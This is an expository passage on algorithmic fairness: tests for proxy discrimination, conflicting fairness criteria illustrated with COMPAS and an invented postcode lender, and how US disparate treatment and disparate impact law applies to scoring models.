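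One proposed test also requires the association to run in both directions, so that the calculation predicts the group and the group predicts the calculation. If the match had to be perfect, a postcode that matches the group only 80% of the time would not count as a proxy. The test's proponents accept that a perfect match is too much to demand in practice, so the result depends on how strong an association the investigator requires. Even then, a person has to decide whether the use is acceptable. American law, for instance, does not treat hairstyle as a proxy for race, however closely the two correlate, because people choose their hairstyle.

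*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* summarises a definition by Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) that uses a causal diagram. A feature counts as a proxy only if the protected attribute influences it, and there is proxy discrimination if intervening on that feature would change the prediction. If landlords in postcode 0 turn Bs away, group influences postcode, and the lender discriminates by proxy. If instead the groups are religions, and a family's region of origin explains both its religion and where it settled, group does not influence postcode. Postcode is then not a proxy, even though the 1,000 records are the same in both cases.

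Their definition also covers indirect effects. A hiring model might give almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject and a lot to years of programming experience. Since studying software engineering gives people more programming experience, changing an applicant's degree subject would change their experience and therefore their score. The model could then count as discriminating through degree subject, even though it barely uses that feature directly.

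### How the link came about

The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson distinguishes two problems with proxies. The practical problem is that when one proxy is removed, the model relies on another. What she calls the hard proxy problem is to explain what makes a feature a proxy. Without that explanation, nobody can tell when they have removed enough proxies.

As Hellman summarises it, Johnson's view is that a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with acts of discrimination against their group. Johnson calls the usual focus on statistical correlation "a red herring", and on this view a feature could be a proxy without any correlation today. For example, postcode is a proxy if earlier lenders kept Bs out of postcode 0, but not if Bs moved to postcode 1 to be near relatives.

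Hellman objects that this would miss the Facebook group, since people with a genetic risk of cancer would look for one another's company even in a society that had never mistreated them. She also objects that Johnson chooses between theories partly by whether an example feels "morally dubious", and so may be tracking what people think is wrong rather than what a proxy is.

Hellman proposes that we admit this. On her account, calling a feature a proxy means saying that we should treat a decision based on it as if it were based on the protected attribute. Whether we should depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes and not others, and both questions are disputed.

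Hellman distinguishes two views of discrimination, one based on reasons and the other on causes. Suppose an employer sincerely tries to ignore race but unconsciously rates a Black applicant as less qualified. This is racial discrimination if race only has to cause the decision, but not if race has to be the employer's own reason. Hellman takes the causal view. Under the reasons view, almost nothing in machine learning would count as a proxy, because a model has no reasons of its own.

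She argues that some attributes are protected because treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them. On her view, a feature is therefore a proxy if the protected attribute causally affects the decision through it and using it sends a message similar to using the attribute itself. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, sends much the same message as rejecting women. Favouring applicants whose parents didn't go to college does not send a similar message to favouring a race, even if a university does it to admit more Black students. Rejecting people because of their ZIP code is a closer case, and she thinks ZIP code is plausibly a proxy because people associate its use with redlining.

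This fits intuitions about familiar features but works less well for large profiles. A weighted combination of 58 variables can track race closely without expressing anything. Under Hellman's account, using it would seem acceptable, unless a calculation could demean someone without anybody recognising it as an insult. Neither she nor Johnson could classify the invented postcode from the table alone, because the As and Bs have no history or public meaning.

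### Where the tests disagree

Two more features show how much the results of the statistical tests can differ. One is a weak clue of the kind described in the previous section, a yes-or-no fact that is true of 55% of Bs and 45% of As and is unrelated to repayment. The other, whether an applicant has an account more than 25 years old, is modelled on length of credit history, which the Federal Reserve found to be partly a proxy for age. Suppose 500 applicants are under 40 and 500 are over 40, and 50 of the older ones have such an account. Those 50 default at a rate of 2%, the other older applicants at 6% and the younger ones at 10%.

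| Test | Postcode | Weak clue | Old account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information above 0.1 bits | Proxy (0.28) | Not a proxy (0.007) | Not a proxy (0.05) |
| Most revealing region, B = 19 | Not a proxy (4) | Not a proxy (1.2) | Proxy (no upper limit) |
| Most revealing region, B = 3 | Proxy | Not a proxy | Proxy |
| Some usefulness comes from the group | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy |
| All usefulness comes from the group | Proxy | Proxy | Not a proxy |

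Everyone with an old account is at least 40, but the account also helps predict repayment. The blind model scores people with one about six points lower than everyone else, and four of those points remain after adding whether a person is over 40 as an input. Whether the account counts as a proxy depends on whether the concern is that the lender can identify older people or that it rewards them for their age.

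The weak clue reveals almost nothing about a person's group, yet all its predictive value comes from its link to group membership. A lender with no other feature would score people with the clue at 10.5% and people without it at 9.5%. With a cut-off of 10%, it would refuse 55% of Bs and 45% of As for a reason that has no bearing on repayment. A compliance department that screened features by how much they reveal about group membership would let this one through.

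### What each test needs

Nearly all of these tests require someone to know who belongs to which group. Swisher argues that the mutual-information test needs no new data, because developers can use the records they used to train and validate the model. That is true only if those records include the protected attribute, and American lenders' records often don't. Lenders usually estimate race from names and addresses instead, and errors in these estimates make proxies look weaker than they are. Sharma describes an estimate that assigns a 90% probability to every true member of a group and 10% to everyone else. A region where the group's real share is 95% then appears to have a share of 86%, and the feature falls below the test's threshold unless the user lowers it.

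Sharma's correction for this assumes that the errors are unrelated to the feature being tested. That assumption fails for ZIP codes, the best-known proxy, because the standard method of estimating race uses people's addresses. So lenders that have to estimate race can't use the correction to test ZIP codes. Prince and Schwarcz suggest allowing or even requiring firms to collect data on protected groups, and sharing some of it with regulators.

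The tests also differ in what they require. Anyone who has a model's decisions and the applicants' groups, including a regulator or a plaintiff, can calculate mutual information. Sharma's test needs the features and the groups but neither the model nor the outcomes, so a lender can run it before building a model. Refitting a model takes the full training data, including outcomes, which in practice only the lender or an agency with powers like the Federal Reserve's can get. Changing one feature and watching the score requires only the ability to query the model, while Datta and colleagues' search needs its code. The causal tests depend on a diagram that experts have to agree on. The moral tests depend on history and social meaning, which are more for a court or legislature to judge than for a data scientist.

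Companies are best placed to run most of the statistical tests, but they have reasons to keep the results private. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, is suing Workday over its software for screening job applicants. In May 2026 the court denied him the company's bias-testing data, after accepting Workday's account that its lawyers had selected the data and that the testing served as legal advice. According to Swisher, lawyers now advise employers to have counsel direct such tests. Swisher proposes instead that public agencies assess models before anyone uses them, and that the organisation planning to use a model hand over the training data, features and validation results.

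## Can a calibrated prediction also be fair by other measures?

Besides testing a model's inputs for proxies, researchers compare the scores and decisions that different groups receive. This avoids arguing about what a proxy is, but several reasonable measures can't all be equal across groups unless the groups have the same average outcomes or the model never makes a mistake.

### Four criteria and the complaints behind them

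In the formulas below, S is a person's score, Y is the outcome (1 if the person defaults, 0 if they repay), D is the decision (1 if the lender refuses, 0 if it approves) and G is the person's group. A vertical bar means "among people with", so P(Y = 1 | S = s) is the share of people with score s who default.

Calibration within groups means that a score matches the actual default rate in each group separately:

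P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

If a score is not calibrated within each group, a predicted default risk of 13% can correspond to different actual default rates in groups A and B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that this gives anyone using the score an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. Some researchers use a much weaker condition called sufficiency, which requires each score to correspond to the same default rate in both groups, even if that rate differs from the score. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, note that a score equal to one minus the true risk would satisfy this condition, although it ranks everybody backwards.

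Equal error rates, also called equalised odds or separation, compare people whose outcomes were the same:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

The top line concerns the false positive rate, the share of good payers whom the lender refuses. The bottom line concerns the false negative rate, the share of defaulters whom it approves. The typical complaint comes from someone who would have repaid but was refused, and who finds that this happens more often to people in their group. Lenders can't usually calculate these rates for new applicants, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The invented lender can calculate them because its records cover only people who got loans.

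Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, leave the outcome out altogether:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The complaint here is simply that one group gets fewer loans. The American four-fifths rule is a looser form of the same comparison. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this criterion well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. A conditional version compares only people who are alike in some legitimate respect L, such as income:

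P(D = 1 | L = l, G = A) = P(D = 1 | L = l, G = B)

The result then depends heavily on who chooses L. If the invented lender is allowed to count postcode as legitimate, it passes, because it refuses everyone in postcode 1 and approves everyone in postcode 0, whatever their group.

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, concerns individuals. For someone in group B with profile x, it requires that

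P(S(G←A) = s | X = x, G = B) = P(S(G←B) = s | X = x, G = B)

S(G←A) is the score this person would have received as an A, after changing everything about them that their group affects. The criterion corresponds to the complaint "I would have got the loan if I had been one of them". Checking it requires a causal model of how group membership shapes people's lives. As with the causal definition of a proxy, the postcode score fails only if group influences where people live. The criterion is very strict because, according to *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, a prediction is counterfactually unfair if any variable is sensitive to the protected attribute. Even a score based on income would fail if discrimination had lowered Bs' earnings.

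### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers studying educational and employment tests showed in the 1970s that definitions of fairness could conflict, as Matsui Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026). The problem became widely known in 2016 through an argument about COMPAS, a commercial score developed by Northpointe that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Scores run from 1 to 10, and 1 to 4 count as low.

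The news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. According to its article *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters kept only the people assessed before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and generally counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

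| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a medium or high risk score, while white reoffenders were more likely than Black reoffenders to have a low one. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same for both groups, and ProPublica's own figures largely support that.

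Critics also attacked ProPublica's method. Some preferred a cut-off of 7 to 4, but Chouldechova found that large gaps in error rates remained at 7. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error changed the figures in the bottom row but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Neither point resolved the central disagreement about which figures ought to be equal.

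### Why the figures could not agree

Chouldechova explained the dispute with a short equation. In it, p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, as in the bottom row of the table.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of people whom the tool flags wrongly. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

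FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups. If one group has a base rate of 50%, its false positive rate is 30% (1 × 0.43 × 0.7). If the other has a base rate of 20%, its false positive rate is 7.5% (0.25 × 0.43 × 0.7). Raising the second group's false positive rate to 30% while keeping its false negative rate the same would lower its PPV from 70% to 37%.

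The COMPAS figures necessarily fit the equation exactly. Putting the white base rate into the Black defendants' equation, with everything else unchanged, lowers their false positive rate from 45% to 27%. Putting the Black base rate into the white defendants' equation raises theirs from 23% to 38%. By this arithmetic, the difference in base rates accounts for about two-thirds to four-fifths of the gap in false positive rates.

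Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They combined calibration within groups with two conditions they call balance. The average score of people who reoffend must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who do not. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

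In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p, the share of people who reoffend. If y is the average score of people who reoffend and x is the average score of everyone else, then p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). Balance means that both groups have the same x and y, so the left side is the same for both. If their base rates differ, the right side differs. Calibration and balance can then both hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

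The theorem applies to any risk scores, including a human judge's estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can approximately meet all three conditions only in cases close to one of the two exceptions.

Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ between groups, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration. If scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate, so the groups' scores can't have the same distribution. Decisions with both equal selection rates and equal error rates carry no information about the outcome, which *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) describes as random selection.

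### The postcode lender's three choices

The invented lender's postcode score is calibrated overall, because 7% of people with a 7% score default, and 13% of people with a 13% score default. It is not calibrated within groups, because group A's average score is 8.2% but its default rate is 5%, and group B's average score is 11.8% but its default rate is 15%.

Giving the model the group column restores calibration, but if the groups are races, for example, using that column is disparate treatment. It also makes the decisions more unequal, because a lender that refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would now refuse everyone in group B and no one in group A.

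Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a formula that shows what the lender gains and loses. It applies to any score that is calibrated overall:

miscalibration + imbalance = average squared error × (Bs' share of defaulters − Bs' share of repayers)

Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' default rates at the same score, and imbalance is the gap between their average scores among people with the same outcome. Both are weighted averages, with more weight on gaps where there are many people and the groups are well mixed. For the postcode score, the right-hand side is 0.0891 × (75% − 47.2%), or 0.0248.

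| Score | Refused, A and B | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for everyone | 0% and 0% | 0.0250 | 0 | 0.0250 |
| By postcode | 20% and 80% | 0.0160 | 0.0088 | 0.0248 |
| By group | 0% and 100% | 0 | 0.0243 | 0.0243 |

The lender can move unfairness from one column to the other, but the total hardly changes because none of these scores predicts default well. Better predictions would shrink the total. The formula adds gaps with their signs, so gaps that favour different groups can cancel out, and the total can be low even when both gaps are large.

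COMPAS has a similar problem with sex. Women in Broward County reoffended less often than men with the same score, and Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who relied on the score would detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. Northpointe sold a version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court accepted this in 2016 on the ground that it promoted accuracy.

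### How a calibrated score can still discriminate

It is also fairly easy to treat people badly while satisfying calibration within groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, who live mostly in ZIP codes with high default rates. Within each ZIP code, Black and white applicants default equally often. If the bank scores people by ZIP code alone, ignoring income and credit history, its scores are calibrated for both groups, and it can cite them to justify rejecting nearly all Black applicants.

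Suppose that, in the postcode example, savings affect repayment and group no longer does. People with savings default at a rate of 4% and people without at 19%, whichever group they belong to. In postcode 0, 80% of each group have savings, and in postcode 1, 40% do. The postcodes' default rates are still 7% and 13%, but each rate now holds for both As and Bs, so the postcode score is calibrated within groups.

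If the lender scores by postcode and refuses everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%, it refuses 200 people in postcode 1 who have savings and a 4% risk, 160 of them Bs. It also approves 100 people in postcode 0 who have no savings and a 19% risk, 80 of them As. If it scored by savings instead, it would refuse 52% of Bs rather than 80%, and 28% of As rather than 20%. It would make 600 loans with 24 defaults, rather than 500 loans with 35. The lender loses money by ignoring savings, and Corbett-Davies and Goel treat that loss as a sign of discrimination.

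The bank's method works in other settings. Anyone can give the low-risk and high-risk members of a group the same average risk score and stay calibrated. This hurts a group whose average is above the cut-off, since all its members are refused, and protects a group whose average is below it. Designers can also do this unintentionally by overlooking a useful feature, and a calibration test does not reveal the omission.

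### What error rates measure

Among people who would have repaid, the postcode score in the variant refuses 19% of As and 79% of Bs. Comparing these error rates would therefore have revealed the problem, which checking calibration did not. But if the lender switches to savings, the rates are still unequal, at 25% and 48%, even though the lender now treats everyone with the same risk the same way.

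The main objection to error rates is that they depend on how risk is distributed within each group as well as on how the lender behaves. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that fairness depends on whether everyone faces the same cut-off, or margin, whereas error rates average over people far from it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Equalising error rates can do harm. In the Broward County data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Suppose society wanted to detain anyone with a risk above 25%. To equalise false positive rates with as little loss as possible, the courts would need cut-offs of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. Some low-risk white defendants would go to jail and some high-risk Black defendants would go free. Since much violent crime happens between people who know each other, Black communities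 would bear most of the harm from those releases.

Making a model less accurate can lower its false positive rate. The researchers blurred the scores of Black defendants by pooling high and low risks until their false positive rate matched that of white defendants. The blurred score ranked a Black reoffender above a Black non-reoffender 57% of the time, compared with 76% for the original score and 50% for guessing. More arrests can also lower the rate. If police arrested many more Black people for minor drug offences and courts released them before trial, the Black false positive rate would fall because more people would be correctly released.

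Defenders of error rates reply that the people who bear the errors are real, whatever the cause of the gap. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a longer penalty to everyone with a high score. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is

(long penalty − short penalty) × (difference in false positive rates)

If a high score added a year to a defendant's sentence, then by ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about 11 weeks more on average than their white counterparts. Kleinberg and colleagues write that such people "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". The argument reverses when a high score brings help, as it does in some federal supervision programmes.

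The organisation also partly shapes the distribution of risk through its choice of which features to collect. When the invented lender began using savings, the gap in false positive rates fell from 60 points to 23. Corbett-Davies and Goel are right that a gap doesn't prove that a model uses worse information about one group. But a large gap is a good reason to check, as long as nobody treats a gap of zero as the target.

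Both tests rely on the recorded outcome, so neither detects bias in the records, such as when police arrest one group more often than another for the same minor drug offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting violent offences, where they think the records are less distorted. They also accept that a single cut-off is not always right, for instance if detention does more harm to one group or if wider access to loans would benefit society in the long run.

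A sensible way to choose between the criteria is to consider how the decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. It suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to further review. Calibration matters most for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold. The choice is harder for lending, because a wrong refusal harms someone who would have repaid, and a wrong approval can leave a borrower with debts and a damaged credit record.

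### How large the conflict is in practice

The theorems concern exact equality, which few organisations need. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted how many combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV remain possible if each may differ between groups by a few points. With a tolerance of five points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart. If overall accuracy replaces PPV, they have an exact formula for the share of possible error rates that qualify:

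share = 4t/d − 4t²/d²

Here t is the tolerance and d is the difference in base rates. If the tolerance is 5 points and the difference is 20 points, the share is 75%.

They then looked in real data for selections that met all three criteria. For a Taiwanese dataset of 30,000 loan customers, where 24% of men and 21% of women had the outcome, they could meet the criteria however many people they selected. For Portuguese students grouped by their parents' education, with a difference of 9 points, they could do so only when selecting between 5% and 55% of students. For a Ukrainian language test, they found no solution, although the difference was only 6 points, between 4% of female and 11% of male students. That gap is large in proportion, and the odds p/(1 − p) in Chouldechova's equation are nearly three times as high for the men.

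These results are a little optimistic because the researchers used the known outcomes to search for a set of people that met the criteria. A model that has only features may not be able to find that set.

Greater accuracy can greatly reduce the gap between groups' false positive rates. Suppose the invented lender has its original base rates of 5% and 15%, and its model catches half of the defaulters in each group. If half of the applicants it refuses in each group would have defaulted, the false positive rates are 2.6% and 8.8%, which many people could accept. If only a fifth would have defaulted, the rates are 10.5% and 35.3%. Elzayn and Goldin found the same pattern in experiments on COMPAS and three other datasets, where adding features reduced the total unfairness. Methods designed to improve one fairness measure tended to worsen another, and the total rose when they reduced accuracy.

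Matsui Smola and Smola calculated how much inequality a useful decision must have when calibration is not required. For yes-or-no decisions, the gap between groups in selection rates plus the larger of their two gaps in error rates must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true positive rate (the share of reoffenders correctly flagged) and the false positive rate. For COMPAS, this minimum is about 3.5 percentage points, but the actual sum is about 45. Most of the inequality in COMPAS decisions is therefore avoidable in principle, but only if scores no longer mean the same thing for each group, which is the property Northpointe defended.

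The same paper proves that meeting any finite list of criteria can't certify that a model is fair, because if the groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will come out unequal. This is less alarming than it sounds, because many such comparisons would interest no one and the theorem does not establish whether the remaining difference harms people.

Several researchers have looked for ways round the conflict. Reich and Vijaykumar, whose work is summarised in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), apply calibration to the scores and equal error rates to the decisions that follow from them. This can work, but Chouldechova's equation still applies to the decisions, so a refusal will be correct more often in one group than in the other. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility* drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. It shows that a rule can give both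 groups equal error rates and equal PPV if people change their behaviour in response to it. This result is theoretical and depends on people knowing the rule and being able to respond.

Some researchers accept that calibration can conflict with other fairness measures and look for the best compromise. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) presents a method that keeps the meaning of a decision the same across groups while bringing their error rates as close together as possible, often with little loss of performance. Changing the data so that base rates match is less reliable. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues, who found that resampling the records seemed to produce parity on the usual measures, but a check against data from an audit study showed a remaining disparity of about 10%.

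## How does US law judge a model that works through proxies?

US courts judge a disputed decision under the doctrine of disparate treatment, which requires the person suing to prove a discriminatory motive, or disparate impact, which does not. They do not test whether a model meets a chosen fairness criterion. Both doctrines developed around decisions that people made using a few criteria, and they fit awkwardly when a model weighs hundreds of features.

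Suppose the invented lender from earlier makes mortgage loans and groups A and B are races, so the Fair Housing Act of 1968 applies. Most of the leading cases concern jobs, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but the Supreme Court has interpreted the two laws in much the same way.

### What counts as intent

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police failed a verbal test more often than white applicants. The Supreme Court held that a neutral rule does not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection merely because it burdens one race more. A challenger must show that the rule stems from a discriminatory purpose.

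The standard account of "purpose" comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Feeney had passed several civil service exams, but Massachusetts considered every qualified veteran ahead of her, including men with lower scores. Anyone could foresee that this would hurt women. The Court upheld the preference because a policy has a discriminatory purpose only if officials chose it at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

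A lender that sees its model refuse 80% of Bs and 20% of As, but keeps the model to limit defaults, is probably not liable under this test, because it is acting in spite of the disparity.

*Davis* and *Feeney* interpret the Constitution, which binds governments. For private lenders, the Office of Legal Counsel reached a similar result in its June 12, 2026 opinion on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its lawyers reason that the Act covers only decisions in which the attribute was a conscious factor, and that a decision made without regard to the attribute would come out the same if the attribute were different. The blind lender passes this test because changing a B in postcode 1 to an A, with the postcode unchanged, leaves the score at 13%. Counterfactual fairness requires letting the postcode change too, which could change the result, but the Office does not apply that test.

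Swisher calls the intent cases "essentially useless" for algorithms, because an optimisation process has no intent. The court in Mobley's suit against Workday dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. But Swisher's view goes a little too far, since people choose the target, the training data and the features, and Swisher accepts that they may have a discriminatory motive. A plaintiff needs evidence of that motive, and statistics can help. Even the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June 9 opinion hostile to disparate impact, allows that statistics can be one sign of intent among others.

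### Proxies chosen on purpose

A lender cannot avoid the ban on disparate treatment by using a neutral substitute for a protected trait. The usual authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kentucky Retirement Systems v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2008), although the employer won. Kentucky's pension plan credited disabled workers with the extra years of service they needed to qualify for a normal pension. Workers who already qualified when they became disabled got no extra years, and they tended to be older. The majority held that age had not "actually motivated" the plan, because age and pension status were different things, the rules applied across the whole system, and they had a clear explanation unrelated to age. According to SCOTUSblog, the majority also took the high cost of a remedy as a sign that money was the motive. Four dissenting justices thought the plan discriminated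 on its face.

Although the employer won, an employer would still break the law if it singled out workers with a certain pension status on the assumption that they were older. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on this rule in note 4 of its credit opinion, where it accepts that lenders who deliberately choose a proxy are liable. The note also quotes an appeals court's examples of proxies, such as grey hair for age and wheelchairs for disability.

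The case is harder if a lender trains its model without thinking about race, but later adds race as a variable, refits the model and finds that the postcode's weight falls to zero. The lender now knows that the postcode predicts default only because it tracks race. If it keeps the postcode, it can say that it wants fewer defaults and merely tolerates the disparity. But the employer in the Court's example also relied on a neutral fact for what it implied about a protected one, and this lender has no other reason to use the postcode. *Feeney* covers decisions that someone "reaffirmed" as well as those they first made, so what the lender learns later should matter. One bad consequence is that a lender can avoid the question by never refitting the model with race included.

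The rule also protects the group that does better under a neutral criterion. In its June 9 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel treats neutral measures as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, a lender that replaced postcode with savings would be discriminating intentionally if its purpose was to approve more Bs, but not if its purpose was to predict better. The Supreme Court may say more in a school admissions case. In October 2026 it agreed to consider whether a group that claims a neutral policy targeted it must also show disproportionate harm (Balingit 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*).

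### How liability without intent developed

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, though both had little to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that this did not matter because Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. An employer could still defend a practice by showing business necessity.

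Whether Congress had really done so is still in dispute. Title VII bars employers from refusing to hire someone, or otherwise discriminating against them, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also bars them from limiting, segregating or classifying people in ways that would "tend to deprive" them of opportunities for the same reasons. Morenoff (2026), in *Title VII's Classification Bar*, objects that the *Griggs* Court relied on the second, rarely used ban and cited it only in a footnote.

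His historical evidence is quite strong. In March 1964, while the Senate was debating the bill, news spread that an Illinois official had barred Motorola from using an aptitude test that fewer Black applicants passed. Nobody in the Senate defended the ruling. Senators argued for weeks over whether the bill would allow the same thing, and it moved forward only after Senator Everett Dirksen added the word "intentionally" to its section on remedies. The Supreme Court has nevertheless kept to its reading. As the Office of Legal Counsel recounts, the Court has since relied on the phrase "otherwise adversely affect", which refers to results rather than intent.

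The Court then narrowed the doctrine. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), it allowed disparate impact claims against subjective judgements such as a supervisor's ratings, but four justices wrote that plaintiffs must isolate the particular practice responsible. A majority adopted that requirement in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989). The case concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the other jobs. The Court refused to infer discrimination from those percentages alone, and it required workers to disprove the employer's justification.

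Congress reversed the part about the employer's justification in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII explicitly. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court extended the doctrine to the Fair Housing Act but warned that a statistical gap alone is not enough. The challenged policy must have caused the gap, and defendants need room to explain the interests their policies serve.

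### The three stages of a claim

Since 1991, a Title VII claim that reaches trial has gone through three stages.

| Stage | Who has to prove it | What they have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The person suing | A particular practice causes a disparate impact |
| Justification | The employer | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity |
| Alternative | The person suing | Another practice would serve the employer with less disparity, and the employer refuses to adopt it |

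The disparity stage usually begins with a comparison of selection rates. The four-fifths rule, which sets a threshold of 0.80 for the ratio of those rates, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Suppose an employer's model picks 300 of 500 white applicants for interview (60%) and 210 of 500 Black applicants (42%). The adverse impact ratio is 42 divided by 60, or 0.70, which is below the threshold. The model would have had to pick 240 Black applicants to reach 0.80.

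The postcode lender does far worse, approving 80% of As and 20% of Bs, a ratio of 0.25. But in the version of the example where only savings affect repayment, the fairer score, which uses savings, approves 72% of As and 48% of Bs, a ratio of 0.67. It fails too, although it treats people with the same risk alike. When the ratio is low, the employer or lender has to justify the model, but the ratio doesn't show that the model works through proxies.

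The ratio can also mislead when approval rates are high or groups are small. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, yet members of the second group are five times as likely to be refused. With ten applicants in each group, six offers to the first and four to the second give a ratio of 0.67, and one more offer to the second group raises it to 0.83. The Guidelines therefore let investigators consider statistical significance alongside the ratio.

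### Which practice caused the disparity?

A plaintiff in the 1970s could point to a diploma requirement as the cause of a gap in outcomes between groups. Swisher argues that a plaintiff facing a model with a hundred features may find no single feature that causes the gap, because it comes from all of them together.

The invented lender shows this with only two features. When its model uses postcode and prepaid phone, the gap between the groups' average scores is 4.3 points. Deleting the postcode and refitting removes 2.7 points. Deleting the phone instead removes only 0.7, because the postcode then substitutes for most of the phone's effect. These add up to 3.4 points, and the remaining 0.9 can't be attributed to either feature alone. With hundreds of overlapping features, no single deletion might change the gap noticeably, and a defendant could then argue that no particular practice caused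 the gap.

Under the 1991 Act, a court may treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if the plaintiff can show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A model with overlapping features seems to fit this exception well. Even without the exception, treating the model as the practice is probably the most sensible reading, since the employer decides to use it as a unit. Courts have begun to consider such claims. Swisher notes that in 2023 a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss a housing claim about an insurer's algorithmic tools for processing claims.

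A plaintiff may do better to challenge one decision about the model, such as the target or the cut-off. Moving the lender's cut-off from 10% to 15% ends the disparity without changing any of the model's features. The choice of target caused most of the harm in the hospital software. These decisions are particular practices in the ordinary sense, since somebody made them and could have chosen otherwise. Plaintiffs have difficulty learning about them in time, because they have to describe the practice before the court orders the company to hand over documents.

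The Office of Legal Counsel would also require that the practice itself, and not outside factors, caused the disparity. In the savings example, Bs have less money for reasons that the lender did not create, so a court that read this requirement strictly might blame those reasons and dismiss the case. But Duke Power had not created the unequal schools that lowered Black workers' test scores either, and it still lost in *Griggs*. The requirement is easier to reconcile with that decision if it means only that the practice turned an existing difference into lost jobs or loans.

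### Whether accuracy is a defence

If the plaintiff proves a disparity, the employer will probably answer that the model predicts well. Nobody agrees on how far this goes.

The Office of Legal Counsel would accept such a model almost automatically. Its June 9 opinion presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and similar requirements are job related. An employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and loses only if the practice has no plausible connection to the job. This view has some support in *Griggs*, where the Court wanted to remove barriers that were "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary", since a test that picks out better workers doesn't seem to be such a barrier.

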